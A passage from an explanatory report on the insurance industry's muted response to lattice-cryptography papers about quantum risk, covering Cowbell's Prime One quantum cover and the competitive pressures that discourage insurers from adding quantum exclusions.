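No insurer, reinsurer, broker, modelling firm or rating agency appears to have publicly changed a policy wording or a price in the week after the lattice papers. Companies in the market had discussed quantum risk before then. AXA XL had made its ten-year estimate, and Intelligent Insurer's *Quantum computing advances could outpace cyber security, warns WTW* had reported the broker's warning. Currat and colleagues had left quantum risk out of their June paper to concentrate on more immediate threats.

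Cowbell had gone furthest, but it too acted months before the papers appeared. Its Prime One policy includes quantum cover in the base form, so buyers do not have to add it separately. Cowbell said organisations with revenues above $250 million hold large stores of data that attract long-term harvesting. It sells smaller companies a different policy, Prime 250, and promised quantum cover only for Prime One.

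The lack of announcements is weak evidence that nothing changed. A week is very little time to rewrite a policy, and an underwriter can raise a quote or ask a new question without announcing it.

Competition may also have discouraged insurers from being the first to add a quantum exclusion, because an insurer that acted alone could lose customers to rivals. S&P Global reported lower prices and broad cover in mid-2026, and quoted Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel as saying that cyber cover was "broader than ever". Reinsurers could put pressure on many insurers at once, and a large share of their contracts renew on 1 January.
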